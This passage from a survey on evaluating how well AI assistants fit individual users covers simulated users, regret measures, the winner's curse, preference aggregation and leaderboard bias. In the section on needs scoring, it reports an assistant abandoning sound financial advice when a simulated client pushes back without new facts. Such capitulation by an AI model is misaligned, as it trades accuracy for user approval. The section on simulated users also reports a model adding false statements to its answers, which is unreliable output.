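*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same assistant. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave complete information at the start. They showed little real uncertainty, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated it too generously, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for one group of people measured against another.

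Each of these habits makes the assistant less likely to misread a simulated user's aims, as when the user states all its constraints at once, or makes a misreading harder to detect, as when the user never objects. However, the people in the study were crowd workers following written instructions about what to want. Experts with aims they can't fully state may differ from simulated users even more.

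*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users understated the assistant's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so they can distort comparisons between groups of users as well as average results.

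*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides some evidence in favour of simulated users. It tested them against 909 conversations between people and assistants, on mathematics tutoring and document writing. When the simulated users had detailed profiles of a person's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments. This is useful for comparing assistants over many conversations, but too loose to show whether one answer served one person.

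#### A simulated user that gives the game away

Sikes and Sreedharan, whose definition of a misaligned request appeared earlier, also tested whether asking questions helps a model find a person's unstated goals. They used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, and removed some of the person's goals from the version the model received. They considered a study with people too expensive, so a DeepSeek model that knew all the goals played the person and answered questions about them.

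DeepSeek's answers contained several kinds of error. It often added false information to otherwise correct replies, such as that the list of goals in the problem file was complete. Sometimes it answered as if the other model could see the hidden goals, replying that there was nothing beyond the human's goals already listed. It also often listed every goal outright, leaving the other model nothing to work out. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count how often each error occurred.

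These errors make the results hard to interpret. After asking questions, Gemma 4 correctly identified all the hidden goals in 55% of the block-stacking puzzles, up from 18% without questions. It may have asked good questions, or DeepSeek may have told it the answers. On puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen 3.5's score fell from 56% to 52%, possibly because of false information. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by checking each message from a simulated user for false statements, goals revealed without a relevant question, and assumptions about what the assistant can see.

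### Correct code, unmet needs

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated users different personalities and the same task. It tested 20 assistants on 806 tasks in six fields, including health, coding and finance. Each simulated user has a card, hidden from the assistant, that describes their needs. One score measures whether the assistant completed the task. A separate score measures whether it met the needs the user expressed, with half credit for partial success.

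The assistant left at least one expressed need partly or wholly unmet in 2,014 (43.8%) of the 4,594 coding conversations that had a score for needs and ended with a program that passed every test. The rate was 22.3% for a professional who wants detailed reasoning and explicit types, 64.9% for a learner who wants concrete examples, and 66.7% for a technologist who wants plain language. In one conversation, Fable 5.1 wrote a program that passed and a worked example that reached the right number, but it wrongly explained the step the user wanted to understand.

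These percentages don't measure how often the assistant misread a user's aims. A need counts only once the user has expressed it, and by then it is part of the request. A conversation counts if even one need is only partly met, and some needs are minor, such as having the assistant acknowledge that a problem is difficult. Deng and colleagues chose the 100 coding tasks partly because earlier models had shown such gaps on them, and only 42.7% of the coding conversations with personas have a score for needs. The figures do show that a passing program can leave a user without the help they asked for, and that the rate, which averages 43.8%, varies threefold between users.

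A high score for needs doesn't guarantee a good fit either. In one finance task, GPT-6 Astra recommended buying put options, then withdrew the recommendation when a simulated client challenged it without offering any new facts. Its score on the experts' rubric fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it received full credit for all three of the client's expressed needs. An assistant that defended its advice might have better served a real client who wanted protection against losses.

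The task score also depends on how much the simulated user volunteers. On the same medical cases, all 20 assistants covered more of the necessary questions with a well-informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried one. The average difference was 7 points. The two patients differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to openness alone. But since simulated users tend to volunteer more than people do, an evaluator who relies on them may overestimate how well assistants draw out missing information.

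Deng and colleagues also used a model to audit whether the simulated users stuck to their cards and facts. In the five fields with an overall verdict, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the simulated users behave like people. GPT-6 Luna did most of the simulating and grading, and was also one of the assistants tested.

### Checking a simulated user against its expert

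An evaluator can test a simulated user much as they would test a model judge. The expert sends a real request and reacts to the assistant's first answer. A simulated version of that expert, built from the sealed note, then reacts to the same answer. Suppose that over 40 tasks the expert objects to 12 answers, while the simulated version objects to 5 of those and 3 others. The simulated version would report a problem on 20% of tasks instead of 30% and miss 7 of the 12 answers the expert objected to. To see how much of this disagreement comes from the expert's own inconsistency, the evaluator can have the expert react to some of the answers again later.

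The expert can also read the simulated messages and mark anything they wouldn't have said or known. If they often mark constraints they would have left out, the simulated user is making the assistant's job too easy. But even a convincing simulation can't object on grounds that the expert never managed to write down in the note.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence supports using a model judge to mark answers against criteria that experts have written, once the evaluator has checked the judge against each expert. It also supports using judges to choose which answers people should look at first. Ariel and Laban have a person inspect every answer that their two judges disagree on or that scores close to the cut-off. An evaluator should also have people inspect a random sample of the remaining answers, because both judges can make the same mistake.

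Suppose a judge flags 30 of 200 answers as misreading the user's aim, and the task owners confirm 18 of them. The owners also check a random 40 of the other 170 and find 4 more. That suggests the judge missed about 17 misreadings and caught only about half of the total. Because the sample is small, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 40, but without the sample the evaluator would have no estimate.

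Researchers can use simulated users to find an assistant's faults before a study with experts, such as never asking questions or forgetting a constraint. Simulated users can also help compare two versions of an assistant, provided the result holds when different models play the user. Current evidence doesn't support using them to estimate how often real experts' aims go unmet, or to compare how well an assistant serves different groups of people. It also doesn't support replacing an atypical expert with a model judge just because the judge agrees with that expert's colleagues.

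## Calculating what each user loses

An acceptance rate shows how often an assistant fails its users, but one failure may cost an expert five minutes and another a week. To measure the size of a loss, an evaluator needs a value for each answer, such as the 0-to-10 scores for fit that the two statisticians gave earlier. A user's regret is then

regret = max over x in C of u(x) − u(y),

where u(x) is the value of answer x to this user, y is the answer they received, and C is the comparison set. C includes y, so regret is never below zero. The same answer can have a small regret or a large one depending on C, so a report should always name the set.

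### Four comparison sets

Suppose the statistician with the convergence warning gives the bare optimizer reply 3 out of 10. These invented scores show four sets the evaluator could use:

| Comparison set | Best score in it | Regret | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other assistants on offer | 5 | 2 | Whether this user should switch |
| 20 answers sampled from the same assistant | 6 | 3 | Whether better selection among its answers would help |
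| The same assistant, told the aim | 8 | 5 | How much the misread aim cost |
| The expert's own ideal | 10 | 7 | How much room for improvement remains |

The best available assistant differs from user to user. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, for most users, a ranking of models based on their own votes had almost nothing in common with the ranking based on everyone's. Some of that mismatch is probably noise, because each person casts few votes. The evaluator should also decide whether users may switch assistants between tasks. Suppose assistant A is worth 0.9 on a user's first task and 0.3 on the second, while assistant B is worth 0.5 and 0.9. A user who always uses A loses an average of 0.1 per task compared with always using B, but 0.3 compared with choosing the better assistant for each task.

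Calculating regret requires finding the best answer in a pool of sampled answers. A rubric may pick the wrong one and make regret look too small. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared two models that predicted which text in a group a community had chosen. The first used only criteria that people could state or a program could check, while the second also learned from the texts. The first model found the community's choice less often in 13 of 16 tasks. It was 6.7 percentage points behind on accepted answers at a mathematics site and 17.1 points behind on academic papers' citations. These were choices by communities, so the gap for a single expert could be larger or smaller. It is safest to have the expert score the pool.

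Regret against the expert's ideal depends on how demanding the expert is, and perhaps no assistant could reduce it to zero. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a tutoring benchmark, where reaching the lowest possible regret requires following every quirk of a user's preferences on each question. No method is expected to do this, so the paper also reports the regret of an "oracle" that knows each user's general preferences from the start. An evaluator can do the same by scoring a colleague's answer alongside the ideal.

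### Separating misread aims from lack of ability

Telling the assistant the aim changes what it knows about the user but leaves its abilities as they were. The evaluator sends the original request again with the expert's sealed note attached, and the expert scores both answers without knowing which is which. The shortfall from the ideal then has two parts:

loss from the misread aim = u(told) − u(received)

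loss from lack of ability = u(ideal) − u(told)

Two assistants can have the same total loss for opposite reasons:

| Assistant | Received | Told the aim | Ideal | Loss from misread aim | Loss from lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

P could have served the statistician well if it had asked a question or read the analysis plan. Q lacked the statistical knowledge it needed, so no amount of context would have helped it much.

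If the expert's note leaves out part of the aim, the assistant will miss that part both times, and the evaluator will mistake this for lack of ability. The longer prompt might also improve the answer for reasons unrelated to the aim. The evaluator can check this by attaching the other statistician's note from a matched-aims pair. If the answer improves just as much, the improvement came from the extra text rather than the aim. An assistant's answers also vary from run to run, so the evaluator should average several runs with and without the note. Sometimes the told answer will score lower by chance. These negative differences should stay in the average, because replacing them with zero would make the loss look larger than it is.

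Benchmarks that give agents the same task with and without key details make a similar comparison. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving the goal vague or unstated lowered the share of tasks agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Some of those agents had stopped to ask for the missing information, so this drop overstates how often agents misread the goal. Leaving out or blurring a constraint lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points, as agents finished the work but broke a requirement they had not been clearly told about.

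*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that search for information and write reports with citations. When a query lost one key detail, the reports often covered less of what the user needed, but the precision of their citations did not change significantly even when queries were fully underspecified. Agents that scored higher on complete queries generally lost more points, which makes sense because an agent that does badly on a complete query has few points to lose. As assistants become more capable, misread aims may therefore account for a larger share of the remaining loss.

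### Generalists and specialists

Suppose an organisation has to choose one assistant for 20 people, 18 generalists and 2 specialists. Values run from 0 to 1:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 18 generalists | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Each of 2 specialists | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.84** | **0.80** | **0.05** | **0.09** |

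If everyone votes for the assistant worth more to them, A wins 90% of the votes. A also has the higher mean, at (18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3) / 20 = 0.84. But each specialist loses 0.5 under A, five times what each generalist would lose under B.

Average regret does not show this. A leads B by 0.04 on both average regret and average value. The two gaps always match, because the value of each user's best option (0.89 on average here) is the same whichever assistant the organisation chooses. Regret adds information only when the evaluator looks at users separately. The organisation could achieve the 0.89 average by giving B to the specialists and A to everyone else.

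With only 8 generalists and the same 2 specialists, A still wins 80% of the votes, but its mean falls to 0.78, below B's 0.80. B has the higher mean when specialists make up more than a sixth of users, but it wins the vote only when they make up more than half.

### False regret from noisy scores

The values in this example are exact, but real values are estimated from a limited number of judgments. Suppose five assistants are equally good for a user, and the evaluator measures each one's value with a standard error of 0.1. The user's true regret is zero, but the highest of the five noisy scores is usually too high, so the user will appear to have missed a better assistant.

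Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, give the constant needed to calculate the size of this error. For five candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score exceeds the true value by an average of

0.520 × √(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.116.

The evaluator would therefore report a false regret of about 0.12. It would be 0.06 with two candidates and 0.19 with 20. The bias is smaller when one candidate is clearly best, because noise then rarely changes which one scores highest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calls this bias the optimizer's curse.

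The bias can make atypical users look badly served when they are not. If each generalist has judged four times as many answers as each specialist, the generalists' standard errors will be half as large. With five equally good assistants, false regret would then be about 0.06 for generalists and 0.12 for specialists.

#### Splitting the sample

The standard remedy is to choose the best candidate with one set of judgments and value it with another:

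1. Divide each user's tasks at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find the assistant with the highest average value for that user.
3. Use the second half to calculate how much more that assistant is worth than the one the user has.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

An assistant that did well in the first half by luck has no advantage in the second, so if all five assistants are equally good, the estimated regret averages zero. Some users will have negative estimates, which should again stay in the average.

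Splitting the data makes each estimate noisier. It also makes regret look too small on average, because an evaluator using only half the data will sometimes pick the wrong assistant as the best. Suppose the organisation chose B, so that each generalist truly loses 0.1. If each assistant's value has a standard error of 0.1 on the full data, an evaluator using half the data will wrongly pick B about 31% of the time, and the estimated loss will average 0.07. Without splitting, it would average 0.12. The specialists' loss of 0.5 under A is large enough that both methods give about 0.50. Since splitting tends to underestimate the loss and not splitting tends to overestimate it, an evaluator can report both figures as a rough range. Every expert would have to judge twice as many tasks to make each half as precise as the full sample.

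Giving every assistant the same tasks also helps, because a hard task then lowers all their scores and need not change which one leads. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of a language model on a set of 64 test questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was too high by 3.09 percentage points on average. When each answered a different eight, the error was 18.87 points. However, the shared design required grading 512 answers instead of 64. Grading the extra answers automatically adds little expense, but experts' time is usually the main expense in a study of fit.

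*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers another remedy, a correction to the winner's estimate that adapts to the strength of the selection bias.

Splitting cannot correct a faulty measure of value. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case in which a model of outcomes is accurate on average, yet none of the gain it predicts from the option it ranks highest is real. The same could happen if a model judge scores a pool of answers and overrates confident ones. It will overrate them in both halves and select a confident answer as the best. The expert should therefore score the answer the judge selected.

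### Why votes do not show how much a user cares

Votes for the better answer are easier to collect than measurements of how much better it is, but a vote counts the same whether the difference is small or large. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) contrast correcting a dangerous medical error with polishing an answer's style, each of which earns one win. They prove that no training method that uses only such votes can always find the model a person would most prefer.

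The Bradley–Terry model could get around this if users compared the same pair many times, since a user who chooses A over B 95% of the time should care more than one who does so 60% of the time. But most users compare a pair only once, which doesn't show how consistent they are.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much value can be lost this way. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value delivered. If the organisation with 8 generalists follows the vote and chooses A, its distortion is 0.80/0.78, or about 1.03.

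In the model, each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with values between 0 and 1 in place of scores. The formula multiplies the gap between two values by β, which measures how closely choices follow values. If β is 5, a user who values x 0.1 higher than y chooses x 62% of the time, 12 points above an even split. If the gap is 1, the user chooses x 99% of the time, 49 points above. A preference ten times as strong therefore shifts the user's choices only about four times as far.

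Votes can therefore fail to reveal the strong preferences of a small group. Suppose 19.9% of users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β at 5, the minority's strong preferences offset the majority's weak ones, and every comparison comes out at 50%. The minority's preferred answer has an average value of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others, but if each user votes only once, no number of votes can identify it. With many answers to choose from, anyone relying on the votes will almost always pick one worth 0.080, for a distortion of about 2.5.

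Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

from one comparison per user. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when it is 5 and about 5 when it is 10. It rises because users whose choices are very consistent will nearly always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value is lost in practice.

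Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It selects a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head votes. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one score per answer to everyone's votes. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice NLHF's when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the assistant close to its original version.

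#### Who counts for less

Fitting a single score gives the least weight to the users who care most. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, the fit weights each user by p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is the probability that the user chooses one of the two answers. A user who is equally likely to choose either has a weight of 0.25, while one who picks the same answer 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of users mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other, and the fit favours the first option no matter how much the 30% lose.

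They also find that majority choice agrees with average value when users' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every user far below it there is another equally far above. The generalists and specialists don't meet this condition, since many users are slightly better off with A and a few are much worse off. Any population in which a few experts have unusual needs is likely to violate it in the same way.

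#### Asking the same user again

Repeated comparisons would recover some of the missing information. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times the same user must compare the same two models on the same task before an evaluator can rank models by average value. If the evaluator estimates each user's gap in value between the two models in the usual way and averages the results, the number of repeats needed grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two models. Halving Δ from 0.04 to 0.02 would require about four times as many repeats. With a better method, the number grows only with log(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats.

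The improvement comes from reducing a bias. If a user chooses A in all four comparisons, the usual estimate of how much they prefer A is infinite, and capping it makes strong preferences look too weak on average. One of the better methods replaces the logarithms in the estimate with sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, which keeps the estimate finite and makes it much less biased.

Both results assume that the repeated choices are independent, but people remember what they chose. Most data also don't contain even two repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that one large public set had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all tasks. Asking experts directly how much better one answer is than another will usually be more practical than having them repeat choices.

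### Guarantees for each group

Low distortion across the whole population can still leave one group badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method, GLHF, that protects each group in a list chosen beforehand. It still requires only one comparison per user, and users can belong to several groups.

GLHF keeps a separate set of probabilities over the possible answers for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the probabilities of all the groups they belong to, observes one comparison from that user, and updates the probabilities for each of those groups. With enough comparisons, GLHF guarantees that each group's distortion is no higher than the limit Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. Each group's distortion is measured against the best fixed mixture of answers for that group, not for everyone.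 The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so protecting small groups of specialists takes the most comparisons.

The guarantee is much stronger for a group whose members share a favourite answer, because the group's distortion can then approach 1. A group such as "statisticians who study individual differences" may therefore benefit more than "statisticians over 45".

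Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a public coffee tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They analysed 3,369 respondents in six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise from 1 to 4, people with children, and people who work from home. They used the ratings to simulate one choice per person and trained each method on those choices. They then used other people's ratings to measure the value each method delivered.

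| Method | Distortion for everyone | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, using group membership | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| GLHF, treating everyone as one group | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| Equal chance of each coffee, no training | – | 1.12 |

For the population as a whole, the trained methods score almost the same. (Distortion can fall below 1 because GLHF can serve different people differently, while the standard is a single mixture for everyone.) But a distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group received about 78% of the value it could have had, compared with 93% at 1.08. NLHF also did worse for that group than handing out coffees at random. Learning from everyone's choices raised the average value but lowered it for several groups.

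The distortion levels are less certain than the ranking of the methods. Brodkey and colleagues had looked at the coffee data before choosing the groups, and they describe the study as exploratory. They treat each step on the rating scale as equally valuable. They also use the same ratings to find each group's best mixture and to measure its value, which produces the bias of the maximum described above. That bias should be largest for small groups, such as the 483 people aged 45 and over, but every method is compared with the same best mixture for each group. In the main test, the simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, a case for which the theory provides no guarantee. With noisier choices (β of 4), worst-group distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

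A second test used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied all the ratings while playing 16 personas, so the test is weak evidence about people.

A guarantee for each group doesn't always hold for the whole population. Suppose three departments are the same size, one group covers departments 1 and 2, and another covers 2 and 3. If an assistant gives full value to department 2 and none to the others, each group receives half of what it could have, a distortion of 2. The population receives a third, a distortion of 3, because department 2 counts towards both groups. Evaluators should therefore include the whole population as one of the groups.

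### Comparing values across users

Adding up regrets assumes that a loss of 0.1 means the same to everyone. Nobody can check this directly. A specialist who scores an answer 0.3 may have lost a day's work, or may just be a harsh grader.

Evaluators can at least calculate how much the assumption matters. With 18 generalists and 2 specialists, choosing A over B gives the generalists 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 points in total and takes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 from the specialists. A is still better on average unless a point is worth more than 1.8 times as much to a specialist as to a generalist. With 8 generalists, the gain is only 0.8, so B is better unless a point is worth less than 0.8 times as much to a specialist as to a generalist. Readers can then judge whether such a ratio is plausible.

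A common unit makes comparisons easier to defend. Evaluators could use minutes of rework, the time a user needs to turn an answer into something that serves their aim. If the dietitian needs 25 minutes to fix the list of breakfasts and would have needed 5 to fix the best answer in the comparison set, the regret is 20 minutes. If starting again would be quicker, the evaluator counts that time instead. Timing the work is better than asking about it afterwards, because the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged how much time AI had saved them. However, an hour may be worth more to one person than to another, and a user who never notices a problem spends no time fixing it.

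A user's loss can also be measured in money. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. The amounts varied sensibly. Replacing an error message with a real answer was worth 6.34 on their scale, while replacing an accurate answer with a more formal and informative one was worth 0.13. However, no one actually paid, and richer users can offer more for the same benefit.

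Whitfill and Slocum also divide each person's amounts by that person's spread, to put everyone on a similar scale. This suits their goal of recovering a single set of preferences, but it can erase the differences that regret is meant to measure. For the generalists and specialists, it would make the gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 equal, and the values would carry no more information than votes.

A gentler adjustment estimates how each person uses the scale and pulls that estimate towards the average when the person has given few ratings. *PEBS* (2026) reports that this improved predictions of people's preferences by 5.7% on average, but the typical improvement was close to zero, and the gain came from a minority of atypical raters. An evaluator who skips the adjustment may therefore misjudge the users whose regret matters most in a study of fit.

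### Which summaries to report

For the 20 users in the example, a report could include these figures:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 90% | 10% |
| Mean value | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mean regret | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Median regret | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean regret of the worst-served tenth | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean regret of generalists | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean regret of specialists | 0.5 | 0 |

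A is ahead on the first four rows, and only the last three show how much the specialists lose with it. The worst-served tenth can be calculated without a list of groups, so it can reveal badly served users whom nobody thought to look for. The group averages show which groups those users belong to. With more users, the evaluator should plot each person's regret, since a mean of 0.05 could also come from 20 people who each lose 0.05.

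The estimated regret of the worst-served tenth is biased upward, as the maximum is. If 20 users all have the same true regret and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the two highest estimates will be about 0.16 too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of each user's tasks to identify the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure that group's regret.

Group averages need their own margins of error, and two specialists are too few to represent specialists in general. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that, by chance, looks badly served. If a group is too small for a reliable average, listing its members' regrets individually is better than merging them into a larger group.

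## Why average preference scores hide badly served users

Calculating regret requires knowing what each answer was worth to each user. Most people choosing an assistant lack this data and rely on a public leaderboard, which combines many strangers' votes into one score per model. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena computes the scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. Voters write their own prompts, so they are task owners rather than outside graders, but a model with a high average score can still serve some of them badly.

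### Few experts among the voters

An average counts every vote equally, so a small group can hardly move it. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, which gets its users' job titles from their résumés. Legal professionals wrote only 3.7% of the prompts about law and policy, and healthcare professionals wrote 11% of those about health.

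Suppose lawyers cast 3.7% of the votes on legal answers. They prefer model B to model A 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 55% of the time. A wins 53.7% of all votes, compared with 55% if no lawyer had voted. Nobody could tell from the total that most lawyers would be better off with B.

Programmers have more influence on the average score. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software.

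Experts' votes seem to differ from other people's. Across more than 108,000 comparisons, Gu and colleagues found that voters' professions helped predict their votes, even after accounting for the topic of the prompt. The test statistic was 305, compared with about 209 expected by chance. That is a modest improvement for so many votes, so profession probably changes the typical vote only slightly, but it could still matter a great deal in a particular field. On coding prompts, software engineers rated all four versions of Claude 4.5 higher than other users did. But engineers' coding questions were more often about running large systems, so the gap may partly reflect what they asked.

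Arena has a separate ranking for the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking as of December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in general, at 1460 and 1465 Elo points. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440. Under the usual Elo formula,

P(higher-rated model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

a gap of 105 points means that Opus would win about 65% of the time. Someone choosing an assistant for expert work would have learned nothing about this from the general ranking.

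However, the comparison changes both the voters and the prompts. Experts may have higher standards, or their harder prompts may expose weaknesses that easy ones don't. An evaluator who wants to know whether non-experts could grade in place of experts needs to separate these explanations by having both groups vote on the same pairs of answers.

### One quality score for everyone

Even with many experts among the voters, the Bradley–Terry model would give each assistant a single score, as if all voters valued the same things. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show what this can hide, using six models, A to F, and two populations of users. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with its own ranking, such as C, B, D, F, E, A. The researchers chose these rankings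 so that every head-to-head result is the same as in the first population.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Result for every pair of models | The earlier letter wins 60% to 40% | The earlier letter wins 60% to 40% |
| Bradley–Terry ranking | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Users whose favourite is in the top three | 60% | 100% |
| Users who like the top three models least | 40% | 0% |

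If each user votes on only one pair, no number of votes can distinguish these populations, but several votes from the same user can. In the first population, everyone who prefers F to A also prefers F to both B and C, while in the second, nobody who prefers F to A does. An evaluator should therefore record which votes came from the same person.

#### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a standard from the theory of elections. Take the first k models in a ranking. The ranking is *locally stable* at k if, for every model x outside the first k,

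share of users who prefer x to all of the first k ≤ 1/k.

The condition is meant to hold for every list length k. In the first population, the top three fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all of A, B and C. Replacing C with F fixes this because everyone's favourite is then on the list.

Local stability protects only groups that make up more than 1/k of users, where k is the number of models on the list. The same 40% would have no claim to a place on a list of two, even though they dislike both A and B. A group that makes up 5% of users has no claim until the list contains more than 20 models, and lawyers with 3.7% of the votes would need a list of at least 28. Local stability is therefore little help to an evaluator who is worried about a few specialists.

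To test the standard, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from Arena data. They ranked 20 leading models separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated users whose rankings were scattered around these 20. When the scatter was small, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the standard for the top four and top five models. With moderate scatter it failed only for the top five, and with wide scatter it never failed, because no large groups of like-minded users remained.

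The category rankings suggest what went wrong. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro led two categories that together supplied 30% of the simulated users, but it came sixth overall. That share is between a quarter and a third, which is consistent with failures only at four and five. These users may have lost very little, though, because the second choices in their categories were the models that came first and second overall. Local stability depends only on the order of users' preferences, so it doesn't distinguish trivial losses from serious ones. An evaluator who finds a failure should also measure the affected users' regret.

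Haghtalab and colleagues also propose two methods that produce more representative rankings. Both were locally stable at every length in the simulation, but the mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a single list of k models, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/k, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer.

The methods also need a lot of data from users. In one run, the method with the stronger guarantee used 39,080 simulated users and a median of 24 comparisons per user, and it had to choose the pairs as it went along. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) notes that about 60% of Showdown's users had cast three votes or fewer.

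### Votes that cancel

In the first population, most of the votes offset each other. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, checked for this in about 89,000 Arena votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They counted a vote as cancelled if another vote on the same two models went the other way. The main text, which defines the measure, gives the share of cancelled votes as 72.28%, while the abstract gives "nearly two-thirds". The calculation here uses 72.28%.

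Votes can cancel even when all voters have the same tastes, so cancelled votes are not necessarily evidence of opposed groups. If these voters judge imperfectly and choose the better of two models 64% of the time, then out of 100 votes, 36 go to the worse model and offset 36 of the 64 for the better one. That makes 72 cancelled votes, almost exactly the observed share.

Grouping the votes is more informative because groups that disagree with each other should still agree internally. When Moondra and colleagues fitted a separate ranking for each language, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about a hundred times as wide as in the global ranking. Grouping votes at random, by task, or by hour produced much narrower gaps than grouping by language.

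A wide gap can mean that a group's voters agree, or that the group has too few voters for disagreement to show. Some groups had only 50 votes for 52 models, and a model that wins its only comparison in such a group gets an extreme score. In Italian creative writing, one voter preferred a Llama model to a GPT model, and another preferred o3 to an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranked all four. The random groups are a good control for this problem if they were as small as the language groups.

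Language probably affects preference scores. Grok 4 ranked among the top five models overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. It may have ranked last because it writes these languages badly, and not necessarily because their speakers have different tastes.

#### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues then looked for a small set of rankings that would represent most votes. They counted a ranking as covering a vote if it gave the winning model at least a 65% chance of winning. The global ranking covered 21% of votes. A set of five rankings covered more than 96%, counting a vote as covered if any of the five covered it.

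This comparison is much less impressive than it looks. Imagine five rankings made up at random, each of which confidently predicts a winner for every pair. Each would cover about half the votes by luck, and the chance that at least one of them covers a given vote is

1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%.

The coverage measure rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. The global ranking covers few votes mainly because it rarely gives any model a 65% chance of winning, whereas a confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote. The five rankings also don't look like five types of user. One set came from prompts in Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian prompts that needed specialist knowledge.

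A fair test would take votes that were not used to fit the rankings and, before looking at who won, assign each vote to one of the five rankings using information such as its language and task. If the five still predicted winners much better than the global ranking, they would represent real groups.

Arena's data don't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as a separate user. Their results can show differences between groups of votes, but not between people. A bilingual programmer, for example, may have voted in two of the groups.

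### Does each person have a different ranking?

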